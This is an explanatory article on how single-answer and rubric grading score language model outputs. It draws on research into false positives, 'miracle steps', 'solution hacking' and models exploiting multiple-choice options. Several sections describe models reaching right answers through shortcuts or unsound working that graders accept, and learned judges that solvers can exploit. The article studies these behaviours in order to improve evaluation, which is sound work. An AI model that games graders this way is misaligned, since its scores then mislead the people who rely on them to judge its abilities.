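# Rubric-based and single-answer grading of language model outputs: when fine-grained scores reflect the reasoning

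## What do single-answer grading and rubric grading measure?

Single-answer grading and rubric grading are two ways to score a language model's response to a problem. The score in single-answer grading depends only on whether the final answer matches the accepted one. Rubric grading uses a written list of criteria, some of which may give credit for steps on the way to the answer. Researchers use these scores to evaluate models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems. Developers often use the same scores as rewards in training, so a flaw in the grading method can affect what later models learn as well as how people rank existing ones.

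Single-answer grading and rubric grading can score the same response differently. A model may use a wrong formula, make a second error that cancels the first, and end on the right number. Single-answer grading gives this response full marks, which is a false positive: credit for a response whose reasoning is unsound. It also gives no credit to a response whose reasoning is correct until a dropped minus sign in the last line. A rubric can in principle treat both cases better, but whether it does depends on what its criteria cover and how much of the model's work the grader can read.

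### The two definitions

Let a be the final answer that the grader finds in a response, and let r be the reference answer, meaning the accepted final result of the problem without the working. Single-answer grading, also called outcome-only grading, assigns the mark

g = 1 if a = r, and g = 0 otherwise.

A program can grade integer answers by comparing digits, but harder problems need a looser notion of equality. The benchmark in *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses both grading methods: it has an Olympiad set with short reference answers and a Research set with rubrics. Under the Olympiad instructions, the grader should accept an equivalent algebraic expression, another name for the same compound, or a number that agrees after rounding to one decimal place. One physics problem asks where a small mass can rest near two larger ones in a rotating frame, to first order in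 a mass ratio α. The reference answer is the point (−R[1 + (5/12)α], 0). Nothing the solver (the model being graded) writes before its final answer affects its mark.

For a rubric, suppose that criterion k is worth wₖ points and that the grader finds it met to the degree vₖ, where 1 means met, 0 means not met, and a fraction stands for partial credit. With n criteria, the score is the weighted sum of the criteria met, divided by the points available:

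S = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which every v is either 0 or 1 and the weights already sum to 1, so no denominator is needed. Some rubrics also contain penalties. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) allows negative weights, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, and limits the score to between 0 and 1. A response can then lose points it earned on other criteria if it contains a fault listed in the rubric.

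OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), the announcement of FrontierScience, includes a marked response to a problem about phthalocyanines, a family of dye molecules. The response earned 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on five of the one-point criteria, so S = 2/5 = 0.4 over those five. A different response could earn its two points on the two criteria that this one failed and also get 0.4, so the total loses most of the detail in the separate verdicts.

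The phrase "single answer grading" has another use in the literature. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a language model scoring one response by itself, in contrast to pairwise comparison, where the model picks the better of two. Single answer grading in this sense doesn't require a reference answer. The paper lists grading with a reference solution separately, as reference-guided grading. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by calling the scoring of one response at a time "pointwise scoring". Rubric scores are usually pointwise, so they would also count as single answer grading in the 2023 paper's sense. Below, the term always means comparing a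 final answer with a reference answer.

### Three choices that people run together

The designer of a grading scheme must decide whether to grade the answer or the steps, whether to give one overall judgment or several, and whether a person or a model does the grading. These decisions are independent, although the word "rubric" tends to suggest that an expert grades the steps in detail.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes what is graded from how finely it is graded. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no statements. Any of these can apply to the finished output or to the intermediate steps. The survey classes HealthBench, a benchmark of medical responses, as an atomic rubric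 applied to the output, with many small criteria that concern the final response. Conversely, a grader can read a whole derivation line by line and give it one mark.

A fine-grained score therefore need not measure reasoning. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests that scientists made to AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), scores eight dimensions from 0 to 10. One is reasoning quality, and the others include the choice of tools, the handling of data files, the quality of the output files and the clarity of communication. In an equal-weight average of the eight, a gain of four points in reasoning quality would raise the score by half a point, and a better-written report could raise it just as much. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell which dimension improved.

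FrontierScience used GPT-5 to grade both sets. On the Olympiad set, GPT-5 judged whether two expressions were equivalent, and on the Research set it applied the rubric. OpenAI states that expert human graders would be preferable but that using them does not scale.

### What each method gains and gives up

Doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote the problems in the Research set as pieces of real research, each meant to take at least three to five hours. Each problem has a ten-point rubric that covers intermediate steps as well as the final answer, and Wang and colleagues count seven points or more as a success. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in their first round of tests, succeeded on 77% of the Olympiad set and 25% of the Research set.

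The gap between those figures could come from differences in the problems, their difficulty or the standard for success, so it doesn't measure the difference between getting answers right and reasoning well. Isolating the effect of the grading method requires grading the same responses both ways. Two papers suggest that the methods measure related things, but that neither score can replace the other. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) graded the same runs both ways for AI agents that analysed biological data. Runs that passed the final-answer check had higher rubric scores on average than runs that failed, but the association was only modest, and the paper treats rubric scores as diagnostics that cannot replace the check. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the steps of mathematical solutions for validity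 and redundancy, and found that higher final-answer accuracy did not guarantee better steps on challenging problems.

The seven-point threshold also turns the rubric score back into a pass-or-fail mark, so a response with 6.5 points counts the same as one with zero. A response can also pass without getting every result right. One rubric, for a problem on waves in a plasma, gives 1.5 points for deriving the condition under which the wave becomes unstable, and a response that earns none of those points can still score 8.5. Wang and colleagues note that other users of the rubrics could report average points or choose another threshold.

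Rubrics take more expert time. Experts wrote both sets, with 42 former olympiad medallists and coaches writing the Olympiad problems and 45 scientists writing the Research problems. But each Research problem went through at least two independent reviews, while an Olympiad problem needed only one. Wang and colleagues say this is partly because rubrics are a newer and "more imprecise" way of grading. Grading with a rubric can also take more model calls. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a separate call for each criterion, so that the verdict on one does not influence the verdict on the next. With ten criteria and three graders, that means thirty calls per response. The FrontierScience grader applies the whole rubric in one call and returns the total.

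Wang and colleagues concede that grading with a rubric is less objective than checking whether two expressions are equal, and that the results depend on the model grader's ability. But under their guidelines, human and model totals should differ by no more than half a point. They also instruct the grader to follow the rubric even when it judges the rubric to be wrong. This keeps the grader's opinions out of the score, but it also means that any mistake by the rubric's author affects the score.

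However, an answer check is only as good as the question and the reference answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed responses on six physics benchmarks. Most of the audited responses that had been marked wrong had lost credit because of a grader's error, a wrong reference solution or an ambiguous question. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one set of physics problems and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. The corrected figures exclude questions that the experts could not repair, so the comparison is not exact, but the exclusion seems unlikely to account for all of such a large change. These errors are all cases of good work marked as wrong, so they don't show how often a correct answer rests on unsound reasoning. Measuring that takes a different kind of audit.

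Rubric grading takes more resources than single-answer grading, but it allows a wider range of questions. Every Olympiad problem must end in one number, one expression or one short phrase. Such answers are harder to devise in biology, so the Olympiad set leans towards physics and chemistry. The Research set doesn't have this requirement and is divided equally among the three subjects. It can include questions about the rationale behind a two-stage synthesis, which have no single reference answer.

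### Where the two methods come from

Rubrics came to machine learning from schools. According to Suskie (2015), *An assessment beach read*, Paul Diederich and two colleagues at the Educational Testing Service analysed comments in 1961 from readers who had sorted thousands of student papers without guidance. They found five factors behind the sorting: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. Only mechanics and wording correlated with scores on the writing tests of the day, so those tests did not measure much of what readers valued. By 1974 Diederich had turned the factors into an early analytic rubric, a rating slip with eight criteria on which ideas and organisation counted double. The word "rubric" appeared in a 1977 volume on evaluating writing, where Richard Lloyd-Jones used it for a five-point guide that teachers would now call holistic.

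In language model research, the choice between grading answers and grading steps arose largely as a question about training. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used grade-school word problems to compare outcome-based feedback, given on the final result only, with process-based feedback, given on each step. It reported final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Measuring trace error required human annotators, who looked for the first major mistake in each solution.

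Two of their models show why they wanted both measures. One learned from final answers alone, apart from five worked examples in its prompt, and the other learned to imitate human solutions. The two models had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. The trace figures are noisy: the first ranges from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to see a mistake, and the range for the second overlaps it. Still, across the experiments, models trained directly against final answers generally made more hidden mistakes.

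Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score candidate solutions so that a system can pick the best. Unexpectedly, a reward model trained only on final-answer labels agreed more closely with the human labels for steps than with the final-answer labels themselves. Using it to choose among the imitating model's solutions reduced trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, nearly as low as the 3.5% achieved with a reward model trained on step labels. So training on final-answer labels can, at least on easy problems, produce a grader that is sensitive to steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to their dataset.

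*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to harder competition mathematics. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, and the team used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The score of a whole solution was the product of the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct, so ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60. When this model chose among many candidate solutions, its choice had the right final answer on 78% of the test problems, well above the rate for a reward model trained on outcomes.

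That experiment used single-answer grading as its test, so it showed that attention to steps helps to find right answers, but not how many of the chosen solutions were sound throughout. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model to label whole solutions as right or wrong, and those labels trained better reward models than final-answer checks did. They attribute the difference to false positives in the final-answer checks, which label a solution as good even if it reaches the right answer by incorrect reasoning.

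Human annotation of steps is reliable but hard to scale, according to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so later work has looked for labels that are easier to produce. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a process reward model is itself a learned judge, which a solver can learn to exploit. A process reward model scores every step, whereas a rubric gives or withholds points only for what its author listed, so an error that no criterion covers does not lower the score.

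### Three meanings of "reasoning process"

For the models of 2022 and 2023, the phrase "reasoning process" was fairly clear, because the step-by-step solution was all the text they produced. Many current models first write a long reasoning text, with trial calculations and abandoned approaches, and then write a response for the reader. The phrase can now refer to the written solution in that response, the longer reasoning text before it, or the model's internal computation, which is the numerical operations inside the network that generate both texts.

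Most rubric graders receive only the written solution. The grader for the Research set, for example, gets the problem, the rubric and the "attempted answer". When Wang and colleagues let GPT-5.2 reason at greater length before it responded, its success rate on that set rose from 18% to 25%. The extra reasoning evidently improved the responses, which were all that the grader scored.

One exception is *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out a physics project and write a paper. It combines automatic checks of the results with an agent grader that can inspect the solver's code, output files and action log. The benchmark uses this arrangement because several criteria, such as those on invented results and literature search, cannot be judged from the paper alone. But even this log records only text and actions. Grading cannot establish its faithfulness, meaning how closely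 it matches the computation that produced the answer. A solver that recognised the answer at once could write out a clean derivation afterwards, and a grader with a rubric would give the derivation full marks.

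## How often does a correct answer rest on unsound reasoning?

To measure how often single-answer grading credits unsound reasoning, someone has to read the working of responses that have already passed the final-answer check. The result is the false positive rate:

F = (right answers with unsound reasoning) / (all right answers).

In correct answers from two versions of one small model, human readers found unsound reasoning about 14% of the time on ordinary competition problems and 53% of the time on olympiad problems. No single figure holds for all language models. The rate is generally lower for stronger models, tends to rise with problem difficulty, and depends on how strictly the reader judges soundness.

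### Six kinds of false positive

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a reward for correct final answers only, and then read its responses. One response gets full marks from a final-answer check but contains three faults. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation, and the only solution is f(n) = n, g(n) = 1. The model tries two other pairs, finds that both fail, and then writes down the right pair without deriving it. It checks this pair only at n = 1 before declaring it a solution. While arguing that no other pair works, it computes f(f(n)) as n² when the correct value is n.

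The team collected 680 responses to 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of fault types, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics checked the responses and revised the list, ending with six types.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | The model infers a general rule from a few cases | It checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2, 3 and concludes that this always holds | 21 |
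| Outcome irrelevance | An error does not affect the quantity asked for | It finds x = −5 when x = 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | The model skips a condition that an operation needs | It divides by x without checking that x ≠ 0, and the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | An unproved assumption happens to fit the case | It assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the largest area does occur there | 18 |
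| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method gives the right number | It cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle Steps | The right expression appears after steps that do not lead to it | After some confused working it writes x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |

Some of these faults are much more serious than others. A strict examiner would deduct a mark for an unchecked division, but the solver may still have understood the problem. Numerical coincidences and Miracle Steps are worse, because the written argument gives no reason to believe the answer. In one response, the model had to undo a transformation six times but undid it only twice. The answer was still right because applying the transformation twice returns every point to where it started.

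Human annotators judged 152 of this model's 403 correct answers, or 38%, to be false positives. Mang and colleagues also trained a second version of the model on rubric scores. Across both versions, the share of correct answers judged to be false positives was 14% on MATH500, 45% on AMC 2023 and 41% on AIME 2024, which are sets of American competition problems, and 53% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The team did not choose these questions for their false positives, so the figures are reasonable estimates for these benchmarks. But they come from a model with four billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

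### Could the model already have had the answer?

In a Miracle Step, a model writes the right answer after a derivation that does not lead to it. To investigate how this happens, Mang and colleagues had the model give a final answer with no working. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations as the text grows, to collect 64 candidate answers, and checked whether the right one was among them. It was for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced Miracle Steps and 63% for those with other kinds of false positive.

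Blind guessing would do far worse, because AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues also doubt that the problems were easy, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones on its first attempt even when it showed its working. They favour memorisation as the explanation, meaning that the model saw the question and its answer in training and can recall the answer but can't reconstruct the derivation.

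The test gives this explanation only modest support. The right answer was also among the candidates for most of the other false positives, and finding it in a list of 64 doesn't show that the model would have picked it. For a problem whose answer is 540, the list also contained 600, 768 and 1200. The taxonomy contains only 21 Miracle Steps, so if the test used those cases, a 20-point gap is about four problems. Mang and colleagues call the link correlational.

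### Why 32 hard questions cannot give a general rate

To see whether stronger models make the same mistakes, the team built a challenge set of 32 questions. The small model had reached the right answer to each question at least once in 32 attempts, but every right answer was a false positive. Four leading models of 2025 each answered every question once, and human annotators read the responses. GPT-5 had 4 false positives among 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8 among 27, Claude Sonnet 4 11 among 26, and o4-mini 12 among 25. o4-mini's count may be too high because the model tended to shorten its working, and the annotators could not always tell whether it had skipped a step in its reasoning or only left it out of the response.

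These results show that the problem also occurred in larger models. They do not show how common it was, because the selection favours questions whose answers are easier to reach than to justify. In one, the task was to find how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy an equation. Claude found the right pair by trial, reported that some other attempts failed, and concluded that there was only one.

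Suppose that questions like these account for a share w of a model's right answers on an ordinary benchmark. The general rate is then

F = w·Fₛ + (1 − w)·Fᵣ,

where Fₛ is the rate on the selected kind of question and Fᵣ is the rate on the rest. The experiment estimates only Fₛ. For GPT-5 that is 14%, and if w were 10%, the general rate would be about 2% if Fᵣ were 1%, and about 10% if Fᵣ were 10%. Even Fₛ is uncertain, since 4 of 29 is compatible with anything from about 5% to 30%.

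*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an earlier and much harsher result, from a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the final answer was right, the whole solution was correct in 12.5% of cases for o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and none for o1-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0. The first two figures match one in eight and one in seven, so the counts behind them may be very small. All of these models are now old, so the result is best read as a record of how often models at the time reached right answers to olympiad problems without a fully correct solution.

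### More attempts, more false positives

Many evaluations give a model several attempts at each problem. One common score, Pass@N, counts a problem as solved if any of N responses has the right answer. This makes false positives more damaging, because one lucky response is enough for the problem to count as solved.

Let s be the chance that a single attempt reaches the right answer through sound reasoning, and u the chance that it reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning. If N attempts are independent, the chance that the problem counts as solved is 1 − (1 − s − u)ᴺ, while the chance of at least one sound solution is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. If the model never solves a problem soundly (s = 0) and u = 0.02, the problem has an 87% chance of counting as solved after 100 attempts, even though the chance of a sound solution is still zero.

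Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found this pattern in Llama and Qwen models of 2024. They compared automatic accuracy, which uses only the final answer, with manual accuracy, which also requires a human reader to find the working free of substantive flaws. The gap persisted as N, the number of sampled responses, grew. It was larger for Pass@N than for Best-of-N, which counts only the response a reward model picks. The false positive rate rose with the difficulty of the benchmark and was higher for general-purpose models than for models specialised in mathematics. A specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general-purpose one with 70 billion.

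Wang, Yang and colleagues give the example of a response to an AIME problem that lists seven steps, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, but states the answer, 245, without performing any of them. In another example, a model evaluates ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318. The true value is about 3.847, but the question needs only the integer part. They count this response as a false positive, although they allowed annotators to disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because readers may disagree about whether an error is a flaw in the reasoning or a slip.

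With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the outcome-trained Qwen model reached the right answer on about 58% of problems, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted at least one of the correct responses as sound on only 26.7%. Gemini was probably too strict. It flagged 295 of the 304 responses that human labelers had rejected, but also 93 of the 555 they had accepted. The true gap between correct answers and sound reasoning is therefore probably somewhat smaller than 31 points.

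### Right answers by an unintended route

So far "unsound" has meant that the written argument contains an error or a gap. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, ask whether a solution uses the ability that the problem tests. They call the failure solution hacking. A solution with the right answer counts as a hack according to three questions:

1. Does a shortcut replace an essential step, one that the problem exists to test?
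2. Does it bypass the targeted ability, as opposed to exercising it by another legitimate method?
3. Does the reasoning fail to establish the answer independently, showing only that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

A chemistry example meets all three conditions. Asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass, a model recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it fitted. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), so its working did not rule them out. Guessing a candidate and checking it can be legitimate. In another problem, a model first reduced the data to an equation linking the masses of the two parts of a salt, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. Ren and colleagues class that solution as clean.

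A hack in this sense need not contain an incorrect step. When the team ran an automatic step checker over solutions with correct answers, it found no errors in 14.7% of the hacked ones and flagged local slips in 53% of the clean ones. The two audits evidently measure different things, and a hack rate is not a direct estimate of F.

In the paper's main mathematical example, the model must find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit integer N. It takes the sixth root of N, about 200,162, tests the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplies runs of six primes until one product equals N. Ren and colleagues say this meets all three parts of their definition, because the model replaces the intended number theory with a local numerical search and verifies only that its candidate matches the product.

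But here matching the product is enough. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes that multiply to N must be its prime factors. Even a mistaken primality test would not matter. Each of the six numbers divides N, and the only prime factors of N are six primes near 200,000. Any two of those multiply to around 40 billion, so a divisor between 200,130 and 200,200 must be one of the primes. If the model really carried out the multiplication, its argument is a complete proof.

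The solution therefore fails the first two tests at most. It may well bypass the ability the problem's author meant to test, but it establishes the answer. That seems to be an objection to the benchmark item more than to the method. A question whose answer anyone can find by a short search and confirm by multiplication is a poor test of derivation. A hack rate that includes such cases combines responses that do not support their answers with questions that do not require the intended reasoning. Only the responses are false positives in the sense used here.

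### How many solutions are hacks?

As a reference for their measurements, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with doctorates in mathematics, physics or chemistry label 300 blinded solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One expert labelled each solution. The experts marked 35.2% of the solutions as hacks, with rates of 45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics.

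Because the team deliberately included many solutions that an earlier automatic auditor had flagged (107 of the 300), so that the experts would see enough hacks, 35.2% is not the rate at which those models hack. It is also not a share of right answers, since the sampling did not depend on whether the final answer was right.

For larger samples the team used a detector in which the same three models vote on each solution. No model judges its own solution, so when one of the three is the solver, the detector flags the solution only if the other two both do. The detector matched the experts' labels on 75.4% of the labelled solutions, and on 75.0% of the 120 that the team had not used to tune it. A detector that marked every solution clean would have matched about 65%. The team's detector found 63 (61%) of the 103 hacks that the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 32 (17%) of 190 clean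 solutions.

The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems from textbooks and easy competitions, 28.3% of solutions to olympiad-level problems, and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions written by experts in many fields. The rate rises partly because only the strongest models solved the easy problems, while the harder sets also include weaker models. For the strongest current model of each family, the rate still rises from 2.2% to 16.1% and then 26.3%. All these percentages include solutions with wrong answers.

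On the harder problems, the share of correct answers flagged for unsound reasoning ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model the team included as a weak reference. For most of the recent models, it was around a fifth. The two-vote rule probably lowers Gemini's figure, since both of the remaining judges had to agree to flag its solutions.

### Adjusting the score

Ren and colleagues turn these verdicts into a corrected score. For response i, let Cᵢ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let Hᵢ be 1 if the detector flags a hack. With n responses, derivation-adjusted accuracy is

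DAA = [C₁(1 − H₁) + C₂(1 − H₂) + … + Cₙ(1 − Hₙ)] / n.

Adjusted accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that the detector did not flag. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the harder problems correctly, and the detector flagged 21.0% of those correct answers, so its adjusted accuracy is 48.1 × 0.79 = 38.0%. Kimi-K3 answered 46.9% correctly with 11.0% flagged, which gives 46.9 × 0.89 = 41.7%. GPT-5.5 leads by 1.2 points on ordinary accuracy but trails by 3.7 points after the adjustment.

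The reversal shows that the choice of score can change a ranking, but it is weak evidence that Kimi-K3 reasons better. With roughly 320 solutions per model, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. Kimi-K3 also gave no response on 7.2% of the problems. If its percentages exclude those problems, counting them as failures would lower its adjusted accuracy to about 38.7% and almost eliminate its lead.

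The detector's errors add more doubt. Ren and colleagues describe their hack rates as lower bounds, because on the expert-labelled set the detector missed 40 hacks and raised only 32 false alarms. But at the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber missed hacks whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks, and the reported rate would be too high. The error rates clearly vary, since the detector flagged almost nothing on easy problems, and a separate correction did raise the earlier auditor's estimates. Still, the 11.0% flagged for Kimi-K3 is lower than the 17% of clean solutions that the detector wrongly flagged in the expert sample, so it's hard to say how much of the difference between the two models comes from real hacks.

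An experiment that did not try to rank models gives better evidence that shortcuts inflate scores. The team told GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro not to use shortcuts, and allowed them to abstain when they had no rigorous solution. Under the strictest of four such prompts, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and abstentions rose from zero to 22.5%, while adjusted accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost marks had come from answers that the detector flagged as hacks. The models mostly did not replace these with proper derivations, which suggests that they had none. In physics, adjusted accuracy dropped from 26.7% to 20.9%, so the models were also abandoning some problems that they could solve.

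### The opposite error: right answers marked wrong

Single-answer grading also rejects correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a rule-based answer checker on four responses from a small DeepSeek model to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. The checker rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a properly marked final answer. Two language models then compared each rejected answer with the reference answer, and both accepted about 87,000 of them, or 38.5%. The team checked 200 of these by hand and found one error.

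The abstract describes this as over 38% of model-generated responses, but the figure is a share of rejected responses. It is less than 9% of the million or more responses that the model generated, which is still a lot of lost credit. The most common cause was ordinary language in one of the two answers, followed by differences in formatting and in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. In training, these errors withhold the reward from correct work. Early in one training run, the checker found no correct attempts for 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for 35%.

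In the physics audit described earlier, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, the experts attributed 194 of 308 apparent failures to a flawed question or reference answer, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. Two benchmarks with rule-based graders accounted for 88 of the 95 grader errors. On one of them, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The reference answer was the equivalent √6P/18, but the grader awarded zero.

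These counts have the same limitation as the 32 hard questions. On four of the six benchmarks, the audit covered only questions on which every attempt had failed, so the counts are weak evidence about responses in general. The counts are also relevant to the hacking results. Ren and colleagues report that about 3% of their sampled items were defective. But when physicists searched specifically for defects in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they excluded 86 of 202 questions. On a benchmark with that many faults, some good solutions will count as wrong under both ordinary and derivation-adjusted accuracy.

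### What visible answer options add

Multiple-choice questions avoid most matching errors, since the grader only has to compare letters. But they give the solver information that an open question would not. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning.

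Some of this gain is luck, so the team subtracts it. If a question has k options, A_MC is accuracy with the options and A_FT is accuracy in free text, exploitation is

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT·(k − 1)/k.

E is the multiple-choice score minus the expected score of a solver that gives its free-text answer when that is right and otherwise guesses at random among the options. If a model scores 90% on four-option multiple choice and 60% in free text, such a solver would score 70%, so E is 20 points.

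A model can get information about the answer from multiple-choice options even without seeing the question. Qwen3-32B, given only the options, scored 13 points above chance. With the question present, a model can also work backwards from the options or eliminate implausible ones. When a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them, choosing the option nearest to its own result explained only about 23% of cases. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably remove the advantage of seeing the options.

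The free-text scores may be somewhat too low, however, because Raman and colleagues graded them with a program that extracts and compares expressions. They removed questions whose reference answers the program could not handle, but it could still reject a correct answer written in an unusual form. Some of the 30 to 40 points may therefore come from the kind of matching error that Xu and colleagues found.

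Elimination is also a sound way to answer a multiple-choice question, and Ren and colleagues exclude it from solution hacking. As with the six primes, the difficulty lies in what the question requires. A high score shows that the model can pick the right option, which may take less than solving the problem. The conference version, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026), also warns that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to the error it made. Raman and colleagues recommend letting the model reason first and only then showing it the options. This works well for models that can then answer with a single letter, but reasoning models start to reason again once they see the options.

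## How does a rubric turn a chain of reasoning into a number?

Whoever writes a rubric decides which steps count, how much the final answer is worth and how many points to deduct for an error. These decisions can reverse which of two solutions scores higher. They can also determine whether a group of models appears to reason better or worse than its final answers suggest.

### Points for checkpoints

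In the simplest design, the grader awards points for each item on a checklist and adds them up. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used such a list to score OpenAI's o1-preview on six diagnostic cases. The model had to name three possible diagnoses, give evidence for and against them, choose the most likely one and recommend three next steps. Physicians awarded one or two points for each part and converted the total to a percentage. The FrontierScience rubrics also add up points.

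An additive total falls when a response leaves out a rubric item. It does not depend on how the response got from one checkpoint to the next, so a response that states a correct intermediate formula without deriving it gets the same credit as one that derives it. A Miracle Step like this would lose points only if a criterion required the missing derivation.

### Matching the steps of a skeleton

A stricter design fixes the whole sequence of steps in advance. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote a "skeleton" for each of the 150 mathematics problems in the ReasoningMath-Plus benchmark. A skeleton is a list of two to ten intermediate claims that together lead to the answer. Three annotators with degrees in mathematics or related fields scored solutions against the skeletons, and the team averaged their scores.

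Let N be the number of steps in the skeleton and M the number that the solution covers correctly. The human score is

score = 7 × (M/N) + A − (P₁ + P₂ + P₃),

with a minimum of zero. A is 3 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each penalty lies between 0 and 1. P₁ is for repetitive or circular reasoning, and P₂ is for a lack of rigour, such as an incomplete list of cases. P₃ depends on the first critical error: if it occurs at step k, the penalty is 1 − (k − 1)/N, so an early error costs more than a late one.

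Consider two invented solutions to a five-step problem whose answer is 48. Solution A establishes all five steps and then writes 84 by mistake. Solution B establishes two steps and then states 48 without deriving it. Before any penalties, the scores are

A: 7 × (5/5) + 0 = 7.0

B: 7 × (2/5) + 3 = 5.8.

Single-answer grading gives A zero and B full marks, which reverses the rubric's order. The rubric's order reflects the reasoning better, and the penalties would probably widen the gap. An annotator who treated B's jump as a critical error at step 3 would deduct 0.6, and could deduct up to another point for lack of rigour. A's slip comes after the last step, so the formula for P₃ gives zero.

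But this order depends on the answer being worth three points. Suppose the answer is worth *a* points out of ten and the steps share the other 10 − *a*. A scores 10 − *a*, B scores 0.4 × (10 − *a*) + *a*, and the two are equal when *a* = 3.75.

| Points for the answer | Solution A | Solution B | Which reaches 7 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | A |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.8 | A |
| 3.75 | 6.25 | 6.25 | Neither |
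| 5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | B |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 | B |

Whether a solution passes also depends on the pass mark. When the answer is worth three points, both solutions pass at 5, only A passes at 6, and neither passes at 7.5. FrontierScience uses a pass mark of 7, which A meets exactly, so a deduction of 0.1 for repetition would make A fail.

### Steps that restate the answer

The answer can count for more than the rubric's author intended, because a criterion that looks like a reasoning step may only repeat the result. If the fifth step in the invented problem is "conclude that the answer is 48", Solution A no longer covers that step, and its score falls to 5.6. Solution B now covers it as well as its other two, and its score rises to 7.2. The rubric still appears to give seven of its ten points for reasoning, but it now ranks B above A, as single-answer grading does.

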